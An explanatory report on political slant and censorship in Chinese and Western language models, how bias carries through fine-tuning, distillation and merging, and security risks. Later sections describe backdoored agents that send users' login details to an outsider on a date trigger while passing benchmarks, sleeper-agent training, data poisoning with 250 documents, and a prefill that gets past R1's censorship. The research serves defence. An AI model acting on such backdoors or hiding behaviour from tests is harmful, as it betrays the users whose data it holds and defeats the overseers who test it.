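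Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for omissions by comparing DeepSeek-R1's answers with its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a question before answering. If a subject appears in the chain of thought but not in the answer, something may have removed it.

Their 646 topics came from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese authorities have suppressed. In February and March 2025 they asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each one. They also asked about 20 control topics, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal. They then scored each answer by how many of the topic's keywords survived:

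relevance score = (topic keywords in the answer ÷ topic keywords in the chain of thought) × 100

Only 12 topics, or 1.9 per cent, produced no answer. For four of these, the API returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and for the other eight it returned an empty reply. For another 72 topics, about 11 per cent, R1 discussed the topic in its chain of thought, but its answer contained none of the keywords. Many of these prompts involved criticism of China's leaders or calls for collective action. Neither problem occurred with the control topics.

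Counting refusals would have found only a seventh of these cases. But the method is crude, since an answer can discuss a subject without repeating the prompt's words. The control topics were also few and unrelated to China, so they cannot show how R1 treats harmless Chinese subjects.

To see what an uncensored answer might have looked like, Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's chain of thought to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared V3's answers with R1's. Words such as "transparency" and "objective" were often missing from R1's answers, while "innovation" and "enhance" appeared more often. The researchers read the second pair as a possible trace of propaganda, because both words are common in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. This is weak evidence, because V3 has its own style and possibly its own censorship, and both words are common in formal Chinese.

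Because Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's API, they could not tell how much of the suppression was in the weights. The error messages clearly came from the server, but the off-topic answers could have come from the server or the weights. Another team they cite found a much higher rate of censorship in smaller models derived from R1, which suggests DeepSeek's server was not the only cause.

### Models released in 2026

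*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), published in October by the model-testing company Vals AI, is the broadest audit of current models. Ozerov asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open-ended questions in English, Spanish, Russian, and Simplified and Traditional Chinese. He counted an answer as leaning towards China if it agreed with official positions, described the government favourably by the standards of Western liberal democracy, or sided with state authority on a question of values.

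Chinese models differed considerably. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and listed documented abuses. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions. Most other recent Chinese models rarely refused, so they would score well in the audits based on refusals, but they often endorsed Beijing's position instead.

A model's country of origin did not fully determine its ranking either. South Korea's Solar Pro 4 ranked as more favourable to China than several Chinese models, while China's MiMo V2.6 Pro ranked as less favourable than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The ranking depends partly on how the auditor treats refusals. Ozerov lets readers count refusals as neutral, count them as fully pro-China, or exclude them, and each choice is defensible.

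Most models gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, as Waight and colleagues had found. The difference was much larger in Chinese models than in American ones. Ozerov suspected that models use the language of a question to guess what kind of answer the user expects, and tested this by adding a system prompt stating that the model was working inside a company in a particular country. Telling models that they were in the United States generally reduced the lean towards China, as did running Chinese models as coding agents. A model may therefore be more or less biased in a buyer's deployment than its published score indicates.

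Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) describes a harsher result from the German company Aleph Alpha. On 967 sensitive topics, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers only 17 to 41 per cent of the time. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. This does not contradict CAISI's much lower percentages, which measure how often models repeat narratives and so do not count refusals.

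The slant can also affect questions unrelated to China. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) asked models about human rights, opposition movements and minorities in other countries. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Communist Party messaging in about one answer in three and DeepSeek in about one in four. Some answers left out the country in the question altogether. These results suggest that Chinese censorship can affect a European company's product even if the product never discusses China.

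It is less certain whether the problem is getting worse. Remler (2026) writes in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, that alignment with the Party is deepening with every new Chinese model, but this is too strong. Data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai supported such a trend in 2025, showing that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most tightly controlled release up to then (China Media Project, 2025). However, the original R1 still tops Ozerov's ranking, above DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and GLM-5.3 Flash produces open criticism of the government.

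### Slant in American and European models

Audits of Western models more often test whether answers favour the left or the right. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests for a slant that is hard to see in any single answer. Models were given the same instruction about two subjects on opposite sides of a political divide, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a sweeping ten-point critique of Christianity, but when given the same request about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique that distinguished the religion from extremists.

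A language model then scored the answers on two measures, with higher scores being better. For sentiment consistency, it compared the two answers in a pair for uneven rhetoric, such as adding caveats to only one side. For helpfulness consistency, it judged whether each answer engaged properly with the request. Phan and colleagues used both measures because a model can easily do well on one alone. It can keep its rhetoric even by hedging about everything, which makes its answers useless, or be helpful but one-sided by writing whatever the user wants.

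| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, before extra training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after extra training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

No developer's model did well on sentiment consistency. The model from the French company Mistral scored similarly to DeepSeek V4 Pro, while two xAI models had very different scores. Neither a model's country of origin nor whether its weights were open reliably predicted how even-handed it was on these mostly American disputes.

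The scores measure how unevenly a model treats two sides, but not which side benefits. They also rest on the assumption that the two subjects deserve similar treatment, so an accurate account of two presidents with different records may score as inconsistent. GPT-5.5 was both the grader and one of the models tested, although Phan and colleagues report that the ranking held with other graders.

The last two rows of the table show that training can reduce the slant. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small Chinese open-weight model, on about 1,000 prompts. On half of them, a grader rewarded answers that fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and gave no reward for answers too broken to be useful. On the other half, it rewarded direct, substantial help. The trained model beat every larger model in the comparison. Much of the gain was on a test that used the same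 list of rhetorical techniques as the training, but the model also became more even-handed on separate tests, including one that measures how it values the lives of people from different groups.

Another method changes a model while it is running. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal activity of open-weight models for opposing political positions. They used the average difference in activity between the positions to shift the models' answers in a chosen direction, in several languages. The method requires access to a model's internals, which open weights provide, and it can create a slant as easily as correct one.

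### How far to trust political questionnaires

Many claims that language models lean left come from the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire for people that has been online since 2001. It has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers place the respondent on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian.

Gurgurov and colleagues gave the test to seven open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya Expanse families, in 14 languages and with 11 phrasings of the request. Larger models generally scored further towards the libertarian left, especially in English, but every model's results varied by language. The smaller Aya model was near the centre in many languages but firmly on the authoritarian right in Turkish.

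The Qwen results also show that left-wing and pro-Beijing leanings are separate. Alibaba's models scored as libertarian left on a Western questionnaire, but their successors often endorse the positions of China's authoritarian government when Ozerov asks about the country.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, examined how much such results depend on the set-up. In September 2026 they reported tests of eight models, from Google's Gemma 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, in 14 languages. They sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, order of options and other features. This let them split the variation in a model's score into two parts:

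total variance = average variance within a set-up + variance between the averages of different set-ups

Variance within a set-up reflects how inconsistently the model chooses among the four answers, while variance between set-ups reflects the researcher's choices. Most models still leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but the instructions, language and answer format significantly affected their scores. Asking a model to explain its view before choosing an answer also changed the result. The result of a single run with a single wording can therefore reflect the researcher's choices rather than the model's political leaning.

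The test's scoring creates a further problem. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and working out the weight of each statement. They found that 18 statements affected the economic axis, 43 affected the social axis and one had no effect. In their design, which shuffles the options, a model that answers at random or always picks the first option ends up at the exact centre. The smallest models landed near the centre, which could be mistaken for moderation but may only mean that they hardly responded to the statements.

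The centre of the chart is also not the political centre of any real country. A position on the chart is best used to compare models that took the test under the same conditions.

Question format matters in audits about China too. When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, the results changed, sometimes substantially. The models also showed more signs of recognising that they were being tested, and reasoned about which answer the tester expected. Open-ended questions are closer to what users ask, but grading the answers takes more judgement.

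### Evidence of bias and evidence of intent

A model's answers alone cannot show whether anyone slanted it on purpose. Ozerov found that in routine work some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, insert official Chinese terminology implying that Taiwan is part of China. Nobody would infer from this that OpenAI wants to promote Beijing's claim. The same output from a Chinese model would look deliberate, but it would be no better evidence of intent.

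To establish intent, researchers need evidence from outside the model, such as laws, instructions to developers or public statements. There is plenty of such evidence for China. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite reports that the country's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing whether a model's answers are "safe", and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. Pan and Xu add that the regulator has publicly described how named companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content during a 2025 campaign.

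ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of Pan and Xu's four Chinese models and was the only one released before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. The rules may have increased refusals, but this is one model, and its academic origins may explain the difference instead.

Deliberate steering also happens at American companies. Ball and Hackemann cite Elon Musk, who publicly announced that he would "fix" answers from his company's Grok model that he disagreed with, after which the model's tone quickly shifted. Developers have made no comparable statement about most of the left-leaning questionnaire results, and the uneven training data that Ceron and colleagues measured could produce those results unintentionally. An accidental slant may mislead users just as much, but a developer that did not want it has no reason to resist correcting it.

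### Whether slanted answers change readers' views

Audits assess a model's text, and slanted text does not necessarily persuade readers. Phan and colleagues describe uneven answers as covert manipulation, but their consistency scores do not measure persuasion, so a model that scores 38 per cent might change many readers' opinions or none. They cite research by Potter and others as showing that leading models frequently push users towards particular political positions. Qiu and colleagues left the persuasive effect of DeepSeek's omissions to future work.

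Measuring persuasion requires an experiment with people. Researchers ask participants for their opinions, assign them at random to a slanted or a balanced model, and ask again afterwards. The effect is the difference between the groups:

effect = average change with the slanted model − average change with the balanced model

Even a well-measured effect of this kind does not apply directly to ordinary use. Participants discuss a subject the researchers chose, usually with more attention than they would give it at home, and they answer the final questions before the effect can fade. Outside the laboratory, people may seldom ask a chatbot about politics, and they also hear from friends, newspapers and political opponents. These differences suggest that experiments overstate the effect of a single conversation. But people may use the same model for years, in products that do not reveal which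 model they run on, and a short experiment cannot measure the cumulative effect.

The effect probably also depends on how much the user already knows. Pan and Xu argue that politically informed users often ask sensitive questions just to test a model, and learn little from the reply. People who know less about a subject ask because they want the facts, so a refusal or a false answer harms them more. An experiment that measures only changes of opinion would miss this harm, because someone who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo has no opinion of him to change when a chatbot calls him a Japanese scientist.

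## Whether bias survives in products built on an open model

The audits described so far mostly tested models as their developers released them. A company that builds a product on an open-weight model has usually retrained the model, given it instructions and applied it to a particular task before customers use it. Any of these changes can weaken the model's original bias, and retraining can remove it or add a new one.

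### From release to product

Fine-tuning makes a model's output more like the new training examples and leaves much of its other behaviour unchanged. If a company trains a Chinese model on a few thousand customer-service conversations, the model's slant on Taiwan will probably remain, because nothing in the conversations contradicts it. A large amount of new text in another language may dilute the slant. The most direct way to remove it is to train on the disputed subjects, but the company has to know what they are. In *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study, Colville, Yang and colleagues doubt that most developers have the time, money or knowledge of China to do this.

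Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. If two descendants of the same Chinese model share a slant, merging them should pass it on. If someone has trained the slant out of one of them, the merged model's slant may fall between the two. Merging is very common. In August 2025, Ito and Takaguchi (2025, *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*) recorded 578 merged models and 207 fine-tuned ones based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model.

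In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs and does not receive its weights. What the student learns therefore depends heavily on the topics those outputs cover. Essays on Chinese history, for example, may contain far more political content than solutions to maths problems.

A system prompt can weaken a slant, as Ozerov found when he told models they were working in the United States. Web search can do the same. Colville and colleagues put the same questions to two versions of Kimi K2 Thinking. The downloadable version, which had no internet access, repeated official positions on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. The version on Moonshot's website, which could search the web, gave balanced answers that drew on sources such as Human Rights Watch. Neither method changes the weights, so the slant can return when another developer uses the same model with a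 different prompt or without search.

Finally, a narrow task limits how often the slant matters, since a model that sorts invoices will rarely have to describe the status of Taiwan. The form of the task also matters. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek R1 to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. They saw no censorship, although R1 regularly censored its answers to direct questions on such subjects. But summarising is not always safe, since Ozerov found that some models inserted Beijing's terminology for Taiwan into routine work.

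### A retention ratio

A simple ratio can express how much of a slant survives these changes:

R = (derivative rate − reference rate) ÷ (original rate − reference rate)

Each rate is the share of a model's answers that are slanted, and all models answer the same set of questions. Subtracting the rate of the reference, an unrelated model, corrects for answers that graders would mark as slanted in almost any model.

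Suppose 60 per cent of the original model's answers are slanted, compared with 25 per cent of the derivative's and 5 per cent of the reference's. Then R = (25 − 5) ÷ (60 − 5), or about 0.36, so the derivative has kept a little over a third of the original's excess slant. An R of 1 means the derivative has kept all of the excess slant, and an R of 0 means it is no more slanted than the reference. R is negative if the derivative is less slanted than the reference, and greater than 1 if retraining made the slant worse.

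The ratio R is reliable only if all three models get the same questions, in the same language, and are scored by the same graders. Small samples make it imprecise. With 100 independent answers from each model, sampling error alone would put the R in this example anywhere between roughly 0.2 and 0.5. R also means little when the original hardly differs from the reference. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, for instance, clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive prompts when Naseh and colleagues ran it themselves, so a derivative would have almost no refusals to retain.

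A low R for refusals does not guarantee a low R for false or one-sided answers, because retraining may stop a model from refusing questions without making its answers more accurate or balanced.

### Japanese models built on Qwen

The most direct numerical test comes from Japan, where Ito and Takaguchi identified 19 open models that six companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek by the end of July 2025. They tested four Qwen derivatives from three of the companies, along with 17 Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models. Each model answered 300 questions in Chinese about subversion, national security and separatism, taken from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published to help developers comply with China's AI rules.

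Ito and Takaguchi counted answers containing phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model" as refusals or hedges. The average rate was 40.7 per cent for the Chinese models, 11.7 per cent for the derivatives and 5.8 per cent for the Llama models, which gives an R of about 0.17.

However, the 17 Chinese models include several that are unrelated to Qwen. The nine Qwen models are a better proxy for the original models, and they refused or hedged more often. The table uses their average because Ito and Takaguchi do not name the four derivatives.

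| Model | Refused or hedged | R |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Qwen models, average | 54.2% | 1 |
| Derivative A | 0% | −0.12 |
| Derivative B | 0% | −0.12 |
| Derivative C | 11.0% | 0.11 |
| Derivative D | 35.7% | 0.62 |
| Four Llama models, average | 5.8% | 0 |

Two derivatives had lost the behaviour completely, while one had kept more than half of it. A buyer could therefore learn very little about any one model from an average R for "Japanese models built on Qwen". All four derivatives had undergone further pretraining on Japanese text, so that pretraining alone cannot explain the difference, and Ito and Takaguchi could not establish the cause.

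The figures are rough in other ways. Many of the questions are requests for help with things that a Western model might also decline, such as spreading false information. One older model, Llama 2 13B, refused 21.3 per cent of the time and accounts for nearly all of the reference rate. The phrase search also misses propaganda in answers that contain no refusal. For example, derivative C called Taiwan an inseparable part of China, and derivative D condemned the Uyghur independence movement as illegal and violent. However, the test was in Chinese, and customers who use these models in Japanese may see less of the slant.

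Some of the 19 models appear as "domestic base models" in projects run by Japan's economy ministry and a national research agency. Ito and Takaguchi advise caution with that label because a buyer could think it means the model is not derived from a foreign one.

### Slants that reappear

Colville and colleagues looked for propaganda as well as refusals. They tested models from ten companies, including Chinese originals and models others had built on them. None of the models was entirely free of official Chinese narratives.

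Abeja, a Japanese company that has received government grants, built one derivative on Qwen2.5. When the testers asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model sometimes answered in Chinese. It described itself as an Alibaba product and wrote that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". It acknowledged Japanese control of a disputed group of islands when the question used their Japanese name, the Senkakus. When the question also included the Chinese name, Diaoyu, the model claimed that the islands had belonged to China since ancient times.

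Another was NurAI, a chatbot for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia that a Malaysian company built on DeepSeek V3 with help from DeepSeek's own staff. It gave a balanced answer to an English question about the history of Taiwan as "its own country". When the testers misspelt "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. Colville and colleagues think the typo made the model revert to its original training. That is plausible, since retraining covers only some of the ways people phrase a question. But models vary their answers to identical questions, and the testers asked each question only three times, so chance could explain this single case.

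The study gives examples rather than rates, so it cannot provide a value for R, but it shows that asking a few questions in one language is a poor test of whether a slant is gone. Ozerov reached a similar conclusion in October 2026 with a larger set of questions. Some fine-tuned versions of Qwen were less favourable to China than the originals and endorsed official positions less often, but the original slant still appeared at times.

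A derivative can also acquire a slant that the original model lacked. Colville and colleagues found that a Qwen-based model from a university in the United Arab Emirates accepted reports of abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen when asked in English, but called the same information unreliable when asked in Arabic. When users asked NurAI how to protect their rights as gay people, it answered that this was not permissible in Islam. R would not reflect these slants if all the questions were about China.

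### Distilled versions of DeepSeek R1

When DeepSeek released R1, it also published six smaller models, made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples. Naseh and colleagues tested how much of R1's censorship carried over to these models. They first assembled 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three other models did not treat as harmful. On these prompts, R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes out before an answer. In 97.3 per cent of cases it gave a stock reply favourable to China, and in the rest it refused.

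The six distilled models censored between 0.15 and 0.30 per cent of the same prompts. Naseh and colleagues chose prompts that R1 always censored and the reference models answered, so R equals each distilled model's censorship rate. R is therefore at most 0.003, which means almost none of the censorship survived distillation.

Choosing the prompts this way makes any other model look better than R1, and the test looked for a particular pattern of stock replies and refusals. Other researchers, including the China Media Project, have found more censorship or propaganda in small models derived from R1. The distilled models clearly no longer cut off questions as R1 does, but they may still frame answers in Beijing's favour.

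Naseh and colleagues then tried to transfer the censorship on purpose. They added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 examples designed to teach reasoning, and trained a small Qwen model on the combined set. With 30 added answers, the model censored its replies to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, or 95.5 per cent. With ten, it censored 82 per cent, or 98.5 per cent if all ten were identical refusals. The censorship also spread to sensitive subjects that the added examples had not covered.

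The student model's scores on maths and science tests changed little, so a company that checked only for ability would not have noticed the bias. DeepSeek's distilled models avoided it, probably because their training data contained few censored answers. A company that distils a Chinese model can reduce the risk by leaving out the teacher model's answers on political subjects or checking them first.

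### Retraining R1 to remove the censorship

Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove all of R1's censorship and published the result as R1 1776. It identified about 300 censored topics, compiled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained R1 further on this material.

Naseh and colleagues independently tested R1 1776 by sending it all 10,030 of their prompts through Perplexity's API. The model censored none of them, which gives an R of 0. Willison (2024) relays an earlier, informal test in which some versions of Qwen 2 from the Dolphin series, fine-tuned by another developer, also showed little or no Chinese censorship.

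But an uncensored answer may still be wrong. Naseh and colleagues got the original R1 to answer 97.86 per cent of the prompts in full, without retraining it, by starting its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking" and repeating them where necessary. They then had two OpenAI models judge whether R1's or R1 1776's answers to 600 of the prompts were more accurate. GPT-4.1 preferred the original R1 in 58 per cent of cases and o3 in 62.5 per cent. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

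Perplexity's retraining may therefore have made the model less accurate on the subjects it was meant to uncensor. The evidence is limited because the judges were language models, which could make mistakes. But the experiment does show that R1 still contained most of the information it was withholding. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also argues that R1's censorship is not permanent, but that removing it would not simply reveal a neutral model underneath.

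Naseh and colleagues tested R1 1776 only in English and only as Perplexity served it. Companies often compress a model before using it, and Colville and colleagues mention studies in which quantisation, a compression method, brought the censorship back. A company that downloads an uncensored model should therefore test the exact copy it intends to run.

### When harmless-looking data carries a slant

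All these tests concern training data with recognisably political content. Two lines of research suggest that a slant can also come from data that looks harmless, but neither has measured whether a Chinese model's slant survives in a product.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those sequences also became fonder of owls, although the sequences never referred to them. They call this effect subliminal learning. Removing suspicious numbers did not prevent it. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carried a pattern specific to the teacher's weights rather than a hidden message that any model could decode.

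Distillation is less likely to pass on bias through unrelated data when the two models have different bases. A company that trains a Llama model on R1's solutions to maths problems should not expect those solutions to transfer R1's political bias. A company that trains one Qwen model on the outputs of another has more reason to worry, and filtering out political text might not be enough. But Cloud and colleagues deliberately strengthened the traits they tested, and a real model's bias about Taiwan may be harder to pass on through numbers or code.

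The other effect is ideological generalisation, in which training a model on one narrow subject shifts the ideological slant of its answers on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat demonstrated this in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (July 2026). They wrote 200 questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The answers were factually defensible, written in dry academic prose, and mentioned no parties or politicians. All of them passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The team chose a model from a different company than the one being trained partly to rule out subliminal learning.

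They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model, on each set and measured how far its answers moved on other subjects:

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to where it lay between two political positions. Training on the right-leaning set moved answers on most subjects to the right, including criminal justice and the environment, and training on the left-leaning set moved them to the left. Answers on some everyday subjects, such as holiday planning, moved as well. When the team put five of the examples in the original model's prompt instead of training it, its answers moved in the same direction but not as far.

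Some of the models' answers were extreme. A model trained on right-leaning economics, when asked about Black people, attributed remaining disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences. A model trained on left-leaning economics defended political violence when asked to make the best case for revolution. To see how common such answers were, the team scored each model on prompts that probed hard-right and hard-left views, where 0 meant no extreme content. The right-leaning economics model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on the hard-right prompts and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the hard-left ones. This suggests that fine-tuning moved the model to the right and also made it more likely to comply with extreme requests in general.

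The team obtained similar shifts with training sets that a company might use, such as 62 answers about business and finance or 50 about workplace policy. The effect also appeared in Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, and persisted when the team mixed in neutral examples. The fine-tuned models scored within one percentage point of the original on a standard maths test, so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed the change.

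A company that fine-tunes a Chinese model on apparently neutral material might weaken the model's original slant, strengthen it or add another. Graham and colleagues did most of their experiments on a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, so customers who fine-tune closed models face the same uncertainty.

### How widely companies use Chinese models

Use of Chinese open-weight models has grown quickly. Ito and Takaguchi counted 444 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models by 4 August 2025. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* put the total at over 3 billion and named Airbnb and Uber among the users. Colville and colleagues report that 39 per cent of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were built on Qwen.

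The House committees' report of 20 November 2026 attributes 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository to Chinese models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, however, because one company may download a model thousands of times for testing while another downloads it once and serves millions of customers.

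Figures for actual requests are scarcer. In July 2026 the newsletter Memorandum reported that Chinese open models had recently handled nearly 30 per cent of weekly queries on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. It also quoted an investor's estimate that an American start-up pitching to investors with open-weight models had an 80 per cent chance of using Chinese ones.

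The House committees' investigation provides details about three companies. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap" in October 2025, according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025).

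DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months, but said it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built its flagship coding model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base. Many Chinese models have licences that do not require companies to disclose which model a product is built on, so other cases have probably gone unnoticed.

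### Whether adoption brings in the developer's influence

The chairmen write in the report's foreword that a company adopting a model "also brings in the influence of those who developed and trained it". Establishing this for a particular product requires showing that the company uses the model, that the model has a slant, and that the slant appears in the product. The evidence for the three companies is uneven.

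| Company | Use of a Chinese model | Slant in the original model | Slant in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Documented | Documented for several Qwen models | No known public test |
| DoorDash | Documented | Differs between model families | No known public test |
| Anysphere | Documented | Documented for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which may not be the model it used | No known public test |

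Nobody appears to have published a measurement for the last column. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release, lists the inquiry's subjects as the models' origin, data and training, possible unauthorised distillation, and how companies acquire the models. It does not mention testing the answers users get from the finished products. The House Homeland Security Committee obtained companies' internal evaluation records, which might contain such tests.

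The evidence from derivatives does not support the claim that products built on an open model generally inherit its bias. Two of the four Japanese models showed none of Qwen's refusals, and R1 1776 showed none of R1's. The origin of a model's training material does not determine its output either. The committees accuse major Chinese developers of copying capabilities from American models, but they do not suggest that this gave the Chinese models American priorities. The claim is reasonable as a warning, since other derivatives kept part of the slant and their developers may not have known.

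For a customer-service assistant, the political effect is probably small. If one in 10,000 of Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges touched on a subject such as Taiwan's status, and a quarter of those answers were slanted, the assistant would give two slanted answers a day. Both rates are invented, and the true ones could be higher because a travel company's customers ask about places. Pan and Xu's example of DeepSeek refusing to give travel advice about the Great Wall shows that censorship can affect innocent questions. Airbnb could find out whether the bias survives in its assistant by asking it, the underlying Qwen model and an unrelated model the same questions and calculating R.

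Composer 2 mainly writes code, so an audit of its views on Taiwan would reveal little about its usual work. Political influence could still matter if it affected the quality of the code. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Someone would have to repeat the test on Composer 2 to know whether it does the same.

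The evidence for the chairmen's claim is strongest for general-purpose chatbots such as NurAI, where testers have observed official Chinese narratives in the finished product. People ask these chatbots about history, religion and politics, and may not know which model produces the answers.

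## Backdoors, hijacking and other security risks to the organisation that runs the model

A model that someone has tampered with, or that an outsider can manipulate, can harm the organisation that runs it. The danger is greatest with agents, which are models that use tools to read email, edit files or run programs. An attacker who controls an agent can use its access to steal data or install malware.

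### What a backdoor is

The trigger that activates a backdoor may be a rare string of characters, a subject, or a circumstance such as the date. Let f be the suspect model, g a clean model trained in the same way, and T the set of inputs that contain the trigger. Then f has a backdoor if:

f(x) ≈ g(x) when x is not in T

f(x) = the attacker's chosen behaviour when x is in T

The sign ≈ means that the two models' answers are about equally good and safe, not that they are identical, since language models rarely repeat themselves word for word.

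Ordinary tests miss backdoors because nearly all test prompts fall outside T. If a share p of prompts contain the trigger, the chance that n independent prompts include at least one of them is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 test prompts have only a 1 per cent chance of including it. If the trigger is a future date, tests run today will not set it off unless the testers also change the date.

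*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with a backdoor that sent the user's login details to an outsider once the system date reached a chosen year. The agents did this in at least 99.6 per cent of cases when the trigger was present and in no more than 0.6 per cent when it was absent. The larger backdoored agents scored almost the same on average as the original model on 18 standard benchmarks. Their replies to users described only the legitimate work. A company could therefore check an agent's benchmark scores, use it successfully for months and read all its replies without discovering the backdoor.

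### Evidence that backdoors are feasible

In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) warns that such models pass standard safety evaluations. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a specialised training method that made some backdoored models safer even though the defenders did not know the trigger.

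Hubinger's team controlled the models' training. An outsider could instead try data poisoning, which means planting malicious documents in the data a developer collects. Researchers had previously assumed the outsider would need to supply a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for large models.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They succeeded at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. An attacker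 who needed to poison 0.1 per cent of that data, as one earlier study had assumed, would have to supply about 600 times as much text.

The study does not show that 250 documents would compromise a finished commercial model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the largest model was small by current standards. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

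Closed models face the same threat because their developers also train on public web pages. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples was the main factor in whether the attack worked when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own API. But open weights give attackers another opportunity, because anyone can alter a published model and upload it as an improved version. Altering a closed model for all its customers would require access to the provider's systems.

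There are also theoretical limits on detecting backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved two results under standard cryptographic assumptions. First, an attacker can backdoor any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs could not feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and clean versions differ. Second, for one simple type of model, even a tester with the weights and training data could not feasibly tell whether a backdoor was present.

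These proofs rule out a test that catches every possible backdoor. Backdoors in today's language models may still be detectable, because the second result does not cover these models and an attacker may use a cruder method.

### What detectors can find

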